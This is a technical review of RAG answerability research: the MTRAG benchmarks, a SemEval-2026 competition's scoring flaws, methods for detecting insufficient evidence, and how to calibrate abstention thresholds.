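The top five results contained on average 89% of the relevant passages for the first question in a conversation. For later questions, they contained 47%, even though a language model had rewritten each question to include the missing context.

Follow-up questions such as "its address?", which make no sense alone, account for little of the drop. Among later questions, recall was 48% for those that made sense on their own and 42% for those that did not. The first questions may have been unusually easy. For two of the collections, Katsis and colleagues took the first questions from existing question sets, and for the other two, annotators wrote them from a document they were viewing.

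MTRAG-UN has many more questions that depend on earlier turns, 45.7% compared with 17.7%. Rosenthal and colleagues found that rewriting raised recall for these questions from 39% to 52%, and for the rest from 40% to 46%. Lupart and colleagues, the competition team from the University of Amsterdam, saw no clear decline in retrieval as conversations grew longer, but their system's replies got worse. This suggests that using a long conversation to write an answer is a separate difficulty from using it to search.

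When retrieval is poor in the full RAG setting, the scoring rule can reward the guessing that the benchmark is meant to discourage. This is because the label "answerable" refers to passages that the annotators found, not to those that a given system retrieves. Suppose the bank does publish a limit for withdrawals abroad, but the chatbot's search misses the page. Given its five passages, the chatbot should abstain, but it would score 0 for doing so. A guess from memory would receive whatever φ the metrics give it, which is usually more than 0.

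Missing evidence also lowers the faithfulness scores of the annotators' own replies. In *MTRAGEval*, the competition proposal by Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, these replies score 0.87 against the marked passages but only 0.65 against the retrieved ones. The same replies score lower because the search failed to return some of the text that supports them.

The rule is defensible as a measure of the whole system, since a customer who gets no answer doesn't care which component failed. But it doesn't measure whether the model judged its evidence well. Measuring that would require relabeling each question according to the passages the system actually retrieved.

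### MTRAG-UN: more unanswerable questions, newer models

MTRAG-UN, published in February 2026, has 666 tasks. Each comes from a different conversation because, according to the competition proposal, a later task from the same conversation would reveal the answer to an earlier one. The benchmark adds two collections of web pages from banks and telecommunications companies. Annotators had to include at least two unanswerable questions in every conversation, and Rosenthal and colleagues favored difficult turns when they chose the tasks. As a result, 28% of the tasks are unanswerable or partially answerable, compared with 15% in MTRAG. MTRAG-UN also adds a category for underspecified questions, which has its own judge.

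Rosenthal and colleagues tested 13 open models. Most still scored worse on unanswerable questions than on others, but DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models often replied that they didn't know. The researchers call this a stark improvement over results on the earlier benchmark, where no model handled such questions well.

They measured the improvement in the Reference setting, with procedures copied from MTRAG. The unanswerable questions therefore almost certainly came without passages, as in the competition, which drew on the same benchmark. This makes the comparison with 2024 reasonably fair, since GPT-4o and the others had also received no passages for such questions. The differences included new questions, an extra sentence in the prompt about asking for clarification, and a new judge of whether replies abstain. That judge, GPT-OSS-120B, was also the best-scoring model in the test.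 Rosenthal and colleagues checked that its judgments agreed with people's about as well as the previous judge's had, so this is probably a minor concern.

Some models therefore improved in how often they abstain when given no evidence. The result doesn't show that they detect when five related passages lack the answer. Rosenthal and colleagues report averages over all question types for the full RAG setting.

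| Measure, Reference → full RAG | GPT-OSS-120B | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.65 → 0.59 | 0.63 → 0.60 | 0.62 → 0.58 |
| Language-model judges | 0.76 → 0.65 | 0.61 → 0.58 | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| RB_alg | 0.46 → 0.37 | 0.42 → 0.37 | 0.43 → 0.38 |

GPT-OSS-120B led on all three measures in the Reference setting. With retrieved passages it led only on the judges' score, because its scores fell further than those of the other two models. It may have answered more of the unanswerable questions once it had passages to draw on, or missing evidence may have lowered its scores more on the answerable ones, and the averages can't distinguish between these explanations.

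An empty input may not be easier for a language model to handle than a misleading one. The models that Thakur and colleagues tested abstained far more often after a search than without one. Bondarenko and colleagues ran three models on the competition's unanswerable questions, all of which had empty inputs. Claude 4.5 Haiku declined 79% of them. Meno-Lite-0.1, a 7-billion-parameter model that the team had trained for RAG, declined 54%, and Qwen2.5 32B declined only 24%. A programmer can easily detect an empty list, however.

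### The empty-passage shortcut in MTRAGEval

MTRAGEval was part of the 2026 round of SemEval, an annual series of competitions in language processing. The organizers' overview, *SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Rosenthal, Shah and colleagues, 2026), reports 107 registered teams and 92 submissions in its abstract. Teams could enter Task A, where they only retrieved passages; Task B, where they were all given the marked passages and wrote a reply; or Task C, where they did both the retrieval and the reply. For Tasks B and C, the organizers ranked teams by the harmonic mean of the three conditioned metrics, 3 / (1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c*), which a single low score pulls down sharply.

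According to IBM's *MTRAGEval* web page, the competition's organizers would withhold the answerability labels during the evaluation and reveal only which collection a question belonged to. But Task B followed the Reference setting, and Bondarenko and colleagues found that all 97 of its unanswerable questions came with no passages, so a program could identify them by checking for an empty passage list.

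Bondarenko and colleagues did this in their winning system. Whenever the passages were missing, it discarded the models' answers and returned "I don't have an answer," which scored a perfect 1.00 on all 97 questions. The same pattern was visible in the original MTRAG data, which the organizers had released for training, so every team had the chance to notice it.

The shortcut had a large effect on scores. The ranking covered 429 questions after excluding the underspecified ones, and the 97 questions make up 23% of them. The winning system scored 0.64, 0.84 and 0.93 on the three metrics, and their harmonic mean gave it an official score of 0.783. If it had answered all 97 questions instead, each metric would have been 0.23 lower and the harmonic mean would have been about 0.55, well below the 0.639 of the organizers' best baseline, GPT-OSS-120B.

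This is the extreme case, because a good model would have declined many of those questions on its own. The system would have scored about 0.74 with Claude 4.5 Haiku's abstention rate and about 0.61 with Qwen2.5 32B's. So the team could probably have beaten the baseline without the shortcut, but only with a model that abstains well.

Bondarenko and colleagues argue that the shortcut does not explain most of their system's performance, because on the answerable questions alone the system scored 0.785 and the best single model 0.782. These scores do show that the replies to those questions were good. But a difference of 0.003 on 285 questions is too small to show that combining seven models helped, and the scores don't show how much of the 0.14 lead over the baseline came from the 97 fixed replies.

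They acknowledge the flaw and recommend giving unanswerable questions irrelevant passages in future. They also mention a second way to exploit the scoring. The faithfulness metric needs no reference reply, so a team can score its candidate replies before submitting and keep the best. Their own system did something close to this by choosing among replies by faithfulness, and they say it is unclear whether the gain reflects better replies or a leak from the evaluation.

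The Task B ranking is therefore a poor measure of abstention. A team could rank high because it added one line of code or because its models recognize missing evidence.

### Second in retrieval, twentieth overall

The shortcut doesn't work in Task C, where each system runs its own search and gets passages whether or not the collection contains the answer. This makes Task C a better test of abstention, though its scores also depend on how well the system retrieves and writes.

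Lupart and colleagues' Amsterdam team came second of 38 in retrieval, but only 23rd of 26 in Task B and 20th of 29 in Task C. Their retrieval score was 0.5475 on nDCG@5, which measures from 0 to 1 how well the top five results put relevant passages first. They attribute the lower rankings to their system making no provision for unanswerable questions, and their Task C scores with and without the override support this explanation.

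| Measure | Without the override | With the override |
|---|---|---|
| RB_alg | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Language-model judges | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Faithfulness | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.56 | 0.49 |

The override can lower a score only when a system answers an unanswerable question or refuses an answerable one. Since nothing in the system encouraged it to refuse, most of the loss probably comes from answering unanswerable questions.

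Lupart and colleagues take the faithfulness score of 0.80 as a sign that the system generally avoided unsupported claims, even on unanswerable questions. They may be right, but a faithful reply can still fail to mention that the answer is missing. The faithfulness metric misses this omission, which the override catches.

Without the override, the system oddly did better with its own search results (0.56) than with the marked passages (0.53). Most of the difference was in faithfulness, which was 0.80 in Task C but 0.59 in Task B. Lupart and colleagues credit their retrieval, and suggest that using GPT-4.1 both to rank the passages and to write the reply kept the two steps aligned. A simpler explanation is that the unanswerable questions in Task B came with no passages, so nothing the system wrote in reply could have support. GPT-4o scored 0.19 for faithfulness on MTRAG's unanswerable questions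 for the same reason. A similar score on the 97 unanswerable questions here could account for about half of the gap.

*5ting at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scored lower than Amsterdam's in retrieval (0.4719 against 0.5475) but higher in Task C (0.5597 against 0.4865). It splits the writing of a reply into separate steps and restricts the reply to the retrieved evidence. The two systems differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of abstention, but it shows that a system with better retrieval can still score lower overall.

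Retrieval still affects the quality of replies. The organizers' overview lists the compounding effect of retrieval errors among its main findings, and Lupart and colleagues found a correlation of 0.46 between their system's retrieval performance and the quality of its replies to answerable and partially answerable questions. The correlation with faithfulness alone was only 0.08. Better retrieval gives a model more material for its answers, but it doesn't seem to make the model handle missing information more carefully.

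A company using these benchmarks to choose a chatbot model should therefore run the unanswerable questions with retrieved passages, and count wrong answers and wrong refusals separately. The released data include the labels and document collections needed to do this. The two counts would also reveal a model like Llama 3.1 8B, which declined a third of the unanswerable questions partly because it declined so many of the others.

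## How a system detects that its evidence is insufficient

A developer whose chatbot answers too many unanswerable questions can add an answerability detector, which estimates whether the passages contain enough information to answer the question. Most detectors take the question and the passages and output a score or a verdict. When the score falls below a threshold, the system abstains or searches again. For the customer who asked about a daily limit abroad, a good detector would give the bank's five passages a low score, even though one contains a daily limit and another concerns withdrawals abroad.

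### Search scores measure relevance

Every retriever already scores its passages by comparing their words or embeddings with the query's, so using those scores to detect insufficient evidence takes almost no extra computation. The system could abstain whenever even the best passage scores low.

This works for subjects that the collection doesn't cover, such as a gardening question sent to the bank. It fails when the foreign limit is missing, because the page with the domestic limit is about daily limits and cash withdrawals and so scores high. Neither kind of comparison checks whether the passage contains the requested fact. Retrievers also score each passage separately, so the scores don't show when two passages together answer a question, as in the *Parasite* example.

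Chen and colleagues built pairs of closely related cases, one with sufficient passages and one without, and measured how often a method gave the sufficient case the higher score. Ties count as half, and guessing gives 0.5. UPR, which ranks a passage by the probability a language model assigns to the question given that passage, averaged 0.721 across six datasets. It reached 0.946 on questions about new Wikipedia material but only 0.541 on IIRC, where an answer often needs facts from several articles. CRAG, which uses a small trained model to grade each passage, averaged 0.632.

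Such scores depend heavily on how researchers construct the insufficient cases. In the HotpotQA pairs, Chen and colleagues had replaced a needed passage with a distractor. The distractors shared fewer words with the question, so a simple measure of word overlap identified the sufficient case with an accuracy of 0.941. When the researchers added the same 20 passages to both cases in each pair, accuracy fell to 0.510. A developer who tests a search score on badly matched passages could easily conclude, wrongly, that it detects missing answers.

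### Scoring each sentence

Lajewska and Balog trained a classifier to look for the answer itself. It is a version of BERT, a small language model, that takes a question and one sentence and outputs the probability that the sentence contains at least part of the answer. The score for three passages is

score = (*m*₁ + *m*₂ + *m*₃) / 3,

where *mᵢ* is the highest sentence probability in passage *i*. The system treats the question as answerable if the score is above 0.25. Here is the calculation for three of the bank's passages, with invented probabilities.

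| Passage | Sentence probabilities | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Price list with the 2% fee abroad | 0.20, 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Blocking a lost card while travelling | 0.05, 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Daily limit at home | 0.60, 0.15 | 0.60 |

The average of the last column is 0.30, so the system would wrongly treat the question as answerable. If the classifier had given the third passage's first sentence 0.30, because the passage concerns only withdrawals at home, the average would be 0.20 and the system would abstain. The threshold is low because an answer often appears in only one passage, and a single passage that scores above 0.75 is enough to pass it.

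To train and test the method, Lajewska and Balog built a dataset called CAsT-answerability from the questions of a research competition in conversational search, for which annotators had already marked the parts of passages that answered each question. They took up to five relevant passages and five randomly chosen non-relevant ones per question, and tested the detector on every set of three. It classified 89.1% of these sets correctly. ChatGPT-3.5 reached 83.9% when it judged one passage at a time and a set counted as answerable if at least one passage was judged to contain an answer.

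The 89.1% result provides little evidence that the method detects missing answers. Of the 4,539 sets, 4,035 were answerable, so labelling every set answerable would have been right 88.9% of the time. All the sets also came from only 38 questions, and the non-relevant passages were chosen at random rather than being the closest misses a retriever could find.

Lajewska and Balog also added training examples from SQuAD 2.0. Accuracy on single sentences rose from 75.2% to 77.9%, but accuracy on sets of three passages fell from 89.1% to 84.8%. They attribute this to SQuAD answers usually being short, such as a name or a number, and fitting in one sentence. A classifier that has learned to expect such answers may give low scores to sentences that contain only part of a longer answer. Suppose a customer asks how to dispute a withdrawal, and each of three passages describes one step. The system answers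 if each passage scores 0.35, but if the extra training lowers each score to 0.20, it abstains even though the passages contain the full procedure.

The numbers fit this explanation. An accuracy of 84.8% means about 690 errors. Only 504 sets were unanswerable, so the system must have rejected at least about 180 answerable ones.

### Entailment models and prompted raters

An entailment model takes a passage and a statement and outputs whether the passage supports the statement, contradicts it or does neither. A question alone isn't enough, because the model needs a statement to check. A prompted rater is a general language model that receives a definition of sufficient context, the question and the passages, and judges whether the passages are sufficient. Joren and colleagues compared both approaches on their 115 hand-labeled cases.

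| Method | Needs a known answer | Accuracy | Sufficient cases recognized | "Sufficient" verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example | No | 93.0% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, instructions only | No | 87.0% | 87.1% | 88.5% |
| FLAMe, a smaller model trained to rate text | No | 87.8% | 93.5% | 85.3% |
| TRUE-NLI, an entailment model | Yes | 82.6% | 72.6% | 93.8% |
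| Search for the answer string | Yes | 80.9% | 75.8% | 87.0% |

Gemini's 93% accuracy is 107 correct verdicts out of 115, with a 95% confidence interval of about 87% to 96%. The worked example added seven correct verdicts, and the entailment model got only two more right than the string search. The table therefore supports the claim that a good rater outperforms both methods that use the answer key, but it does not support much finer distinctions. Joren and colleagues deliberately made the cases hard by adding closely related text to insufficient contexts.

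FLAMe can process only short texts, so the researchers split each context into chunks of 1,600 tokens and called the whole context sufficient if any chunk was. This method can miss a sufficient context when the answer combines facts from different chunks. If one chunk names the director of *Parasite* and another gives his year of birth, neither alone is enough to tell when the film's director was born. The method can also call a context sufficient when its chunks conflict, for example if one gives a limit of €300 and another gives €500.

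Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024. In 2026, Chen and colleagues gave the same rating prompt to a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, which averaged 0.784 on their paired cases. It did worst on NeoQA, a dataset of invented news stories where the insufficient cases lack a needed article, scoring 0.676. A 1.5-billion-parameter model given the prompt scored 0.540, barely better than guessing. GPT-6 Luna gave both cases in a pair the same verdict in 26% to 57% of pairs, depending on the dataset. Asking for a probability instead of yes or no might have broken some of these ties and raised its score.

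### Telling the answering model to abstain

The answering model can also decide for itself whether the evidence is sufficient, without a separate detector. Setiawan, who edited passages so that they supported wrong answers, tested five ways of getting three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters to do this. Each model received the same questions with four kinds of context.

| Context | The five passages | Right decision |
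|---|---|---|
| Supportive | Passages with the answer, repeated to fill all five places | Answer |
| Degraded | Three places with the answer, plus two highly ranked passages without it | Answer |
| Missing | Five highly ranked passages without the answer | Abstain |
| Misleading | One passage edited to support a wrong answer, plus four without the answer | Abstain |

The simplest prompt had instructions for the model to use only the context but did not mention abstention. A second had instructions to abstain if the context contained too little information, and a third added instructions to reason step by step about whether the context was sufficient.

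The remaining two methods made the model answer again without any passages, then checked this second answer if the model was at least 50% confident in it. One method abstained when the two answers had too few words in common. The other abstained when an entailment model found that any passage contradicted the second answer.

| Method | Answered with misleading context | Answered with supportive context | Wrongly abstained with degraded context |
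|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstention | 58.2% | 91.7% | 2.2% |
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6% | 79.3% | 8.7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 37.8% | 78.5% | 11.5% |
| Comparison of two answers | 13.3% | 33.4% | 55.7% |
| Entailment check | 14.0% | 54.7% | 51.4% |

The last column covers only questions that the model had answered correctly with supportive context and the instruction to abstain.

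With the instruction, no model answered more than 1.0% of the questions whose answer was simply missing. The 12 models that Chen and colleagues tested had a similar instruction, but each answered at least 40.0% of insufficient cases. Two differences may explain the gap. Setiawan's models had to record a decision to answer or abstain in a separate field of their output. Setiawan also removed every supporting passage, whereas many of Chen and colleagues' cases kept some of the needed facts. Models are probably more likely to answer when they have half of a two-step answer than when they have none of it.

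With the instruction, the models declined to answer 378 questions that they had answered without it, even though the context was supportive. The original answer had been wrong in 54.2% of these cases, but in the other 45.8% the user lost a correct answer. Step-by-step reasoning made the models slightly more cautious overall but helped little with misleading passages.

The two methods that use the model's memory detected far more misleading passages, but they also stopped the models from answering many questions with supportive context. The models answered 33.4% of these questions with the comparison of two answers and 54.7% with the entailment check, against 79.3% with the instruction alone. Both methods also depend on what the model remembers. One model abstained on 95% of HotpotQA questions when it had no passages, so there was rarely an answer from memory to compare. In other cases, the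 memory and the edited passage gave the same wrong answer, and the entailment check accepted it.

Across all five methods, the models gave 2,350 answers to questions with misleading context. They repeated the planted answer in 59.6% of these, gave another wrong answer in 36.2% and the correct answer in 4.3%. Setiawan did not test large models, which may handle misleading context differently.

### Signals inside the model

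A model that answers an unanswerable question may still have registered that the evidence is missing. At each layer, a language model computes a list of numbers for every token, its hidden state, and researchers can test what information these numbers contain. Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, trained a simple classifier, or probe, on the last layer's hidden state for the first token of the reply. If **h** is that hidden state, the probe computes

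*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(**w** · **h** + *b*))),

and training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b* so that *p* is high for one class of questions and low for the other. The researchers used 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions from each of three datasets.

They tested three models from before 2024, including Google's Flan-UL2. The figures below are F1 scores for detecting unanswerable questions. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions that a method catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

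| Flan-UL2 | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 46.3 | 13.8 | 6.8 |
| Its replies when the prompt mentions unanswerable questions | 92.3 | 83.9 | 67.3 |
| Probe, with the original prompt | 90.4 | 87.3 | 78.3 |

With the original prompt, the model almost never declined a MuSiQue question, yet the probe identified most of the unanswerable ones. Probes on the first layer, which represents each word without its context, scored at most 48.4 for any model and dataset, so the signal does not come from individual words alone. The models also sometimes generated a reply stating that the question was unanswerable but ranked another reply above it.

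A probe can find information that a model never uses. To test whether Flan-UL2 uses what the probe found, Slobodkin and colleagues removed the part of the model's hidden state that separated answerable from unanswerable questions. Its F1 score on SQuAD 2.0 fell from 50.1 to 31.2, which suggests that the signal influences its replies. Adding one sentence to the prompt achieved most of the probe's performance, and slightly exceeded it on SQuAD 2.0.

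The probes did less well on datasets they had not been trained on. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, found a simpler signal that transfers better. They subtract the average hidden state for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones:

**v** = mean(**h** | unanswerable) − mean(**h** | answerable).

The score of a new question is **h** · **v̂**, where **v̂** is **v** scaled to length 1. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 1) for unanswerable questions and (1, 1) for answerable ones. Then **v** is (2, 0) and **v̂** is (1, 0). A question with the hidden state (2.6, 4) scores 2.6, and a threshold of 2 would mark it as unanswerable. The second number has no effect because its average is the same in both groups.

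In a real model, the vector **v** can be computed at many layers and token positions. Lavi and colleagues added each candidate **v** to the model's hidden states and kept the one that most increased the probability of a reply beginning with "unanswerable". The best layers were near the middle of the model.

The method was tested on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B with four datasets. When training and test questions came from the same dataset, it caught 83.6% and 81.9% of unanswerable questions, slightly fewer than a probe, which caught 87.0% and 86.4%. When the test questions came from a different dataset, the probe's figure dropped by 30.2% on average and the method's by 7.4%. MuSiQue was an exception, where the probe transferred better overall.

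The best threshold differed between datasets, and resetting it brought the results to within 2.6% of those for directions learned on the same dataset. A bank could therefore reuse a direction learned from public data but would need its own labeled questions to set the threshold. Questions with false premises remained difficult. F1 scores on such questions from online forums reached only 59 to 62, even with a new threshold.

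Adding **v̂** at double strength made the models abstain on 96.8% of unanswerable questions, but also on 95.2% of answerable ones. Subtracting it at the same strength reduced abstention to 19.4% and 2.0%, respectively. This confirms that the direction affects abstention, but it may partly represent a general tendency to reply "unanswerable" rather than a judgment about the passages, since Lavi and colleagues chose it for its effect on that word. The score still separates the two kinds of question. Of the 100 scoring errors the researchers examined, 26 came from wrong labels in the datasets.

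Both methods require access to the model's hidden states, so a company that uses a closed model through an online service can't apply them. They also require a new probe or direction for each new model.

### An adapter for answerability

IBM trains a dedicated component for this decision. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Danilevsky, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) describes adapters for the company's Granite models. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that specializes a model for one task and leaves the original weights unchanged. The answerability adapter takes the whole conversation and the passages and outputs "answerable" or "unanswerable". It was trained on conversations based on MTRAG's collection of government web pages. People wrote some of these conversations and a language model wrote the others. A second model checked the labels.

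On SQuAD 2.0, the adapter recognized 68.0% of unanswerable questions and 87.2% of answerable ones. On conversations from MTRAG, it recognized 89.3% and 82.4%, respectively. Multi-turn questions should be harder, so the adapter probably did better on MTRAG because the passages there are less misleading, and perhaps also because IBM trained it on documents from one of the benchmark's collections.

Vraj Shah's *Intrinsics for Answerability Classification*, the documentation for a later version, reports an accuracy of about 90% on MTRAG conversations, compared with 82.5% for GPT-4o. The adapter for a 2-billion-parameter model did as well as the one for an 8-billion-parameter model. Both IBM publications also include a more realistic test, in which the model receives five retrieved passages and the label depends on whether they contain the answer.

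| Model | Unanswerable questions recognized, without → with adapter | Answerable questions recognized, without → with adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.2 8B | 8% → 37% | 97% → 88% |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 7% → 37% | 99% → 89% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 10% → 60% | 99% → 86% |

Here the larger Granite 3.3 model performs much better than the smaller one, a difference not visible in the 90% figures. Even the best adapter misses four in ten unanswerable questions when the passages come from a real search.

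Suppose 20 of 100 customers ask questions the retrieved passages can't answer. Without the adapter, Granite 3.3 8B would correctly abstain on 2 of these questions and wrongly refuse about 1 of the other 80. With the adapter, it would correctly abstain on 12 and wrongly refuse about 11, so the bank would gain ten correct abstentions and lose about ten good answers. That may be worthwhile if a wrong limit could leave a customer abroad without cash, while a customer who gets no answer can call the bank, but it would not be worthwhile for questions about opening hours.

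### Three checks combined

Chen and colleagues designed their method, RINSE, around three ways in which passages can fall short, with a small component for each.

| Component | What it computes | How the bank's passages could mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | How well some passage matches each short stretch of the question | The price list matches "withdrawals abroad" and another page matches "daily limit" |
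| Answer span | How strongly a reading model prefers some phrase in a passage to the option "no answer" | "€500" looks like an answer |
| Joint reading | How closely the hidden state of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, after it processes the question and the top five passages, resembles its state for sufficient evidence | It may register the topic but not the word "abroad" |

RINSE computes its score without generating an answer. It adjusts each of its three component scores for the number of passages, because more text tends to raise them, then puts them on a common scale and adds them with equal weights.

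RINSE averaged 0.837 on the paired cases, compared with 0.784 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.746 for Self-RAG, the best earlier method. It did worst on SQuAD 2.0, where the unanswerable questions most resemble the bank's problem, scoring 0.684 against 0.799 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.752 for Self-RAG. Joint reading alone scored 0.712 there, so the other two components made RINSE worse on these near misses. On NeoQA, coverage alone did better than the full method, because plausible phrases remain in the news stories after the needed fact is gone.

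Chen and colleagues also used pairs of real search results in which one retriever had found all the supporting passages and the other had not. RINSE averaged 0.813 on these, GPT-6 Luna 0.800 and UPR 0.661.

A chatbot has to decide about each question on its own, which is harder than picking the better of two related cases. When the researchers used RINSE to decide whether to call each of their 12 answering models, the models answered 51.1% of insufficient cases, down from 63.6%, and 78.3% of sufficient cases, down from 86.1%. The drop in answers to insufficient cases is useful, but much smaller than the paired results might suggest.

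### Cost, near misses and follow-up questions

The table compares the detectors on three practical points. The decimal figures are Chen and colleagues' paired accuracies on SQuAD 2.0, where guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Extra work per question | Near-miss passages | Follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search or reranking score | None, or 24.5 ms for UPR | UPR: 0.699 | Needs a rewritten question |
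| Sentence classifier | A small model runs once per sentence | Tested with randomly chosen non-relevant passages | Needs a rewritten question |
| Prompted rater | A call to a large model | GPT-6 Luna: 0.799 | Tested on standalone questions |
| Instruction to abstain | None | Small models answer at least 40.0% of insufficient cases | The conversation is already in the prompt |
| Probe or direction | Almost none | Catches over 80% on average within a dataset | Tested on standalone questions |
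| Granite adapter | An extra run of the model | Recognizes 68.0% on SQuAD 2.0 | Takes the whole conversation |
| RINSE | 36.5 ms | 0.684 | Needs a rewritten question |

The times are medians on one powerful graphics processor. Chen and colleagues' answering models took between 92 and 855 ms to write a short answer, so RINSE usually adds little delay, although it took 603 ms or more in one case in 20. An adapter can also be fast. According to IBM Research's *Building AI more like software*, a model that switches to an ordinary adapter must process the conversation and passages again, while a newer type, the activated adapter, reuses the earlier computation. On MTRAG conversations, the activated adapter was about one percentage point less accurate than an ordinary one. IBM offers the answerability adapter for all its Granite 4.1 models.

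For follow-up questions, most detectors depend on the component that rewrites the question. Danilevsky and colleagues tested this component on MTRAG questions that can't be understood without the earlier conversation. Searching with the customer's own words returned 26% of the relevant passages in the top five results. IBM's rewriting adapter raised this to 44%, close to the 48% achieved with rewrites by people.

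The remaining rewriting errors can also cause the detector to approve evidence that doesn't answer the customer's question. If the rewriter drops the word "abroad", the page with the domestic limit is sufficient for the rewritten question, so the detector would correctly approve it and the customer would still get the wrong limit. A detector that also receives the conversation may detect that the customer was asking about withdrawals abroad.

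### Checks before and after the answer

Most of these detectors run before the model writes an answer, so the system can search again or abstain without generating a reply it will discard. Other checks examine the finished reply. An entailment model is more useful at this stage because the reply provides a statement to compare with the passages. That statement must include the relevant context from the question. If a customer asks about withdrawals abroad and the chatbot replies "the daily limit is €500", a checker that sees only the reply will find support for it in the bank's passages without checking whether the limit applies abroad.

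Danilevsky and colleagues offer a second adapter that rates how well the passages support each sentence of a reply. They flagged a reply as hallucinated if any sentence scored below 0.1. On the question-answering part of RAGTruth, a collection of labeled replies, the adapter caught 77.4% of hallucinated replies, and 67.6% of the replies it flagged were hallucinated. GPT-4 Turbo, prompted to do the same job, caught 90.6%, but only 33.2% of the replies it flagged were hallucinated. If a bank blocked every flagged reply, about one in three of the blocked replies would be good with the adapter, and about two in three with GPT-4 Turbo.

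Some later checks measure the model's confidence in its answer instead, which is a poor substitute for checking the evidence. On NeoQA, whose invented events no model could have learned about in training, Chen and colleagues found that four methods that depend on a generated answer scored between 0.503 and 0.520, close to guessing, while RINSE scored 0.773. IBM has an adapter that estimates how certain the model is, either before or after it answers. Danilevsky and colleagues note that its score can be high even when the documents lack the answer, because the score also reflects what the model knows from training.

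The two kinds of check make different mistakes on partially answerable questions. When a customer compares the Classic and Gold cards, a yes-or-no detector must either block the whole reply, including the four facts the passages contain, or allow it and risk an invented insurance policy. A sentence-by-sentence check can remove the invented policy and keep the rest, but the customer won't learn from it that the insurance terms are missing. It also won't catch an unnecessary refusal, which a detector that ran earlier would reveal because it would have rated the passages as sufficient.

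Systems can also restrict the reply while the model is writing it. Signé, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, developed a method for fields such as aircraft maintenance, where a paraphrased instruction may not comply with the approved manual. Once the model opens a quotation, the system allows only tokens that continue an exact passage from the documents or close the quotation, and sets the probability of all others to zero. This guarantees that quotations match the documents, but they may still not answer the question.

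## Calibration: when a doubtful answer should be withheld

Someone has to choose a threshold before a detector's score can determine whether the chatbot answers. Suppose the detector gives the bank's passages a score of 0.7 for the question about the daily limit abroad. Whether the chatbot should answer depends on what the 0.7 is a probability of, and on how much more harm a wrong limit would do than no answer.

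### Two probabilities

The score could estimate the probability that the passages are sufficient or the probability that the chatbot's answer would be correct. If *s* is the probability of sufficient passages, then

P(correct) = *s* · *a* + (1 − *s*) · *b*,

where *a* is the share of correct answers when the passages are sufficient and *b* the share when they are not. With *s* = 0.7, *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.4, the answer has a 75% chance of being correct.

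In practice, *b* can be large. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 answered 35–62% of questions correctly despite insufficient context. Some answers came from the models' training, and others were easy to guess, such as which of two bands has more members. *a* is below 1 because models sometimes fail to combine facts in the passages.

A general assistant mainly needs the probability that its answer is correct. A bank that wants to trace every figure to a page also needs the probability that the retrieved passages are sufficient to support the answer. Some methods estimate only whether the passages contain the answer. *Predictable Failure in Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) describes one that does this from the search scores in under a millisecond, but it can't predict whether the model will answer correctly from those passages.

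### Calibration and discrimination

An estimate is calibrated if it matches how often the event occurs. When a calibrated detector gives a score of 0.8, the passages are sufficient in about 80% of cases. When a calibrated estimate of correctness is 0.8, about 80% of the answers are correct. The same scores can be calibrated for one of these events but not the other, as in this invented example with 200 questions.

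| Score | Questions | Passages sufficient | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 90 (90%) | 80 (80%) |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 (60%) | 25 (50%) |
| 0.2 | 50 | 10 (20%) | 20 (40%) |

These scores are perfectly calibrated for sufficiency. As estimates of correctness, they are too high by 0.1 in the first two rows and too low by 0.2 in the third, where the model often answers from memory. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages such gaps, weighted by the number of questions:

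ECE = Σ (*nₘ* / *N*) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|,

where *m* runs over groups of similar scores. For correctness, the table gives 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.125.

Discrimination is separate from calibration and refers to whether good cases receive higher scores than bad ones. Researchers often measure it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5. Chen and colleagues' paired comparisons of detectors, described earlier, also measured discrimination, not calibration.

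Suppose 80% of questions have sufficient passages. A detector that always outputs 0.8 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish sufficient cases from insufficient ones. Another detector might give 0.52 to every sufficient case and 0.51 to every insufficient one. It ranks the cases perfectly, although its scores are badly calibrated. A developer can recalibrate the second detector by replacing each score with the share of labeled questions at that score that have sufficient passages. Recalibration can't help the first detector, because it gives every question the same score.

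### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *L* points. If the answer is correct with probability *p*, the expected score for answering is *p* − *L*(1 − *p*). This is above 0 when

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*).

| Cost of a wrong answer | Threshold | Expected score for answering when *p* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| *L* = 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 |
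| *L* = 9 | 0.9 | 0.7 − 2.7 = −2.0 |

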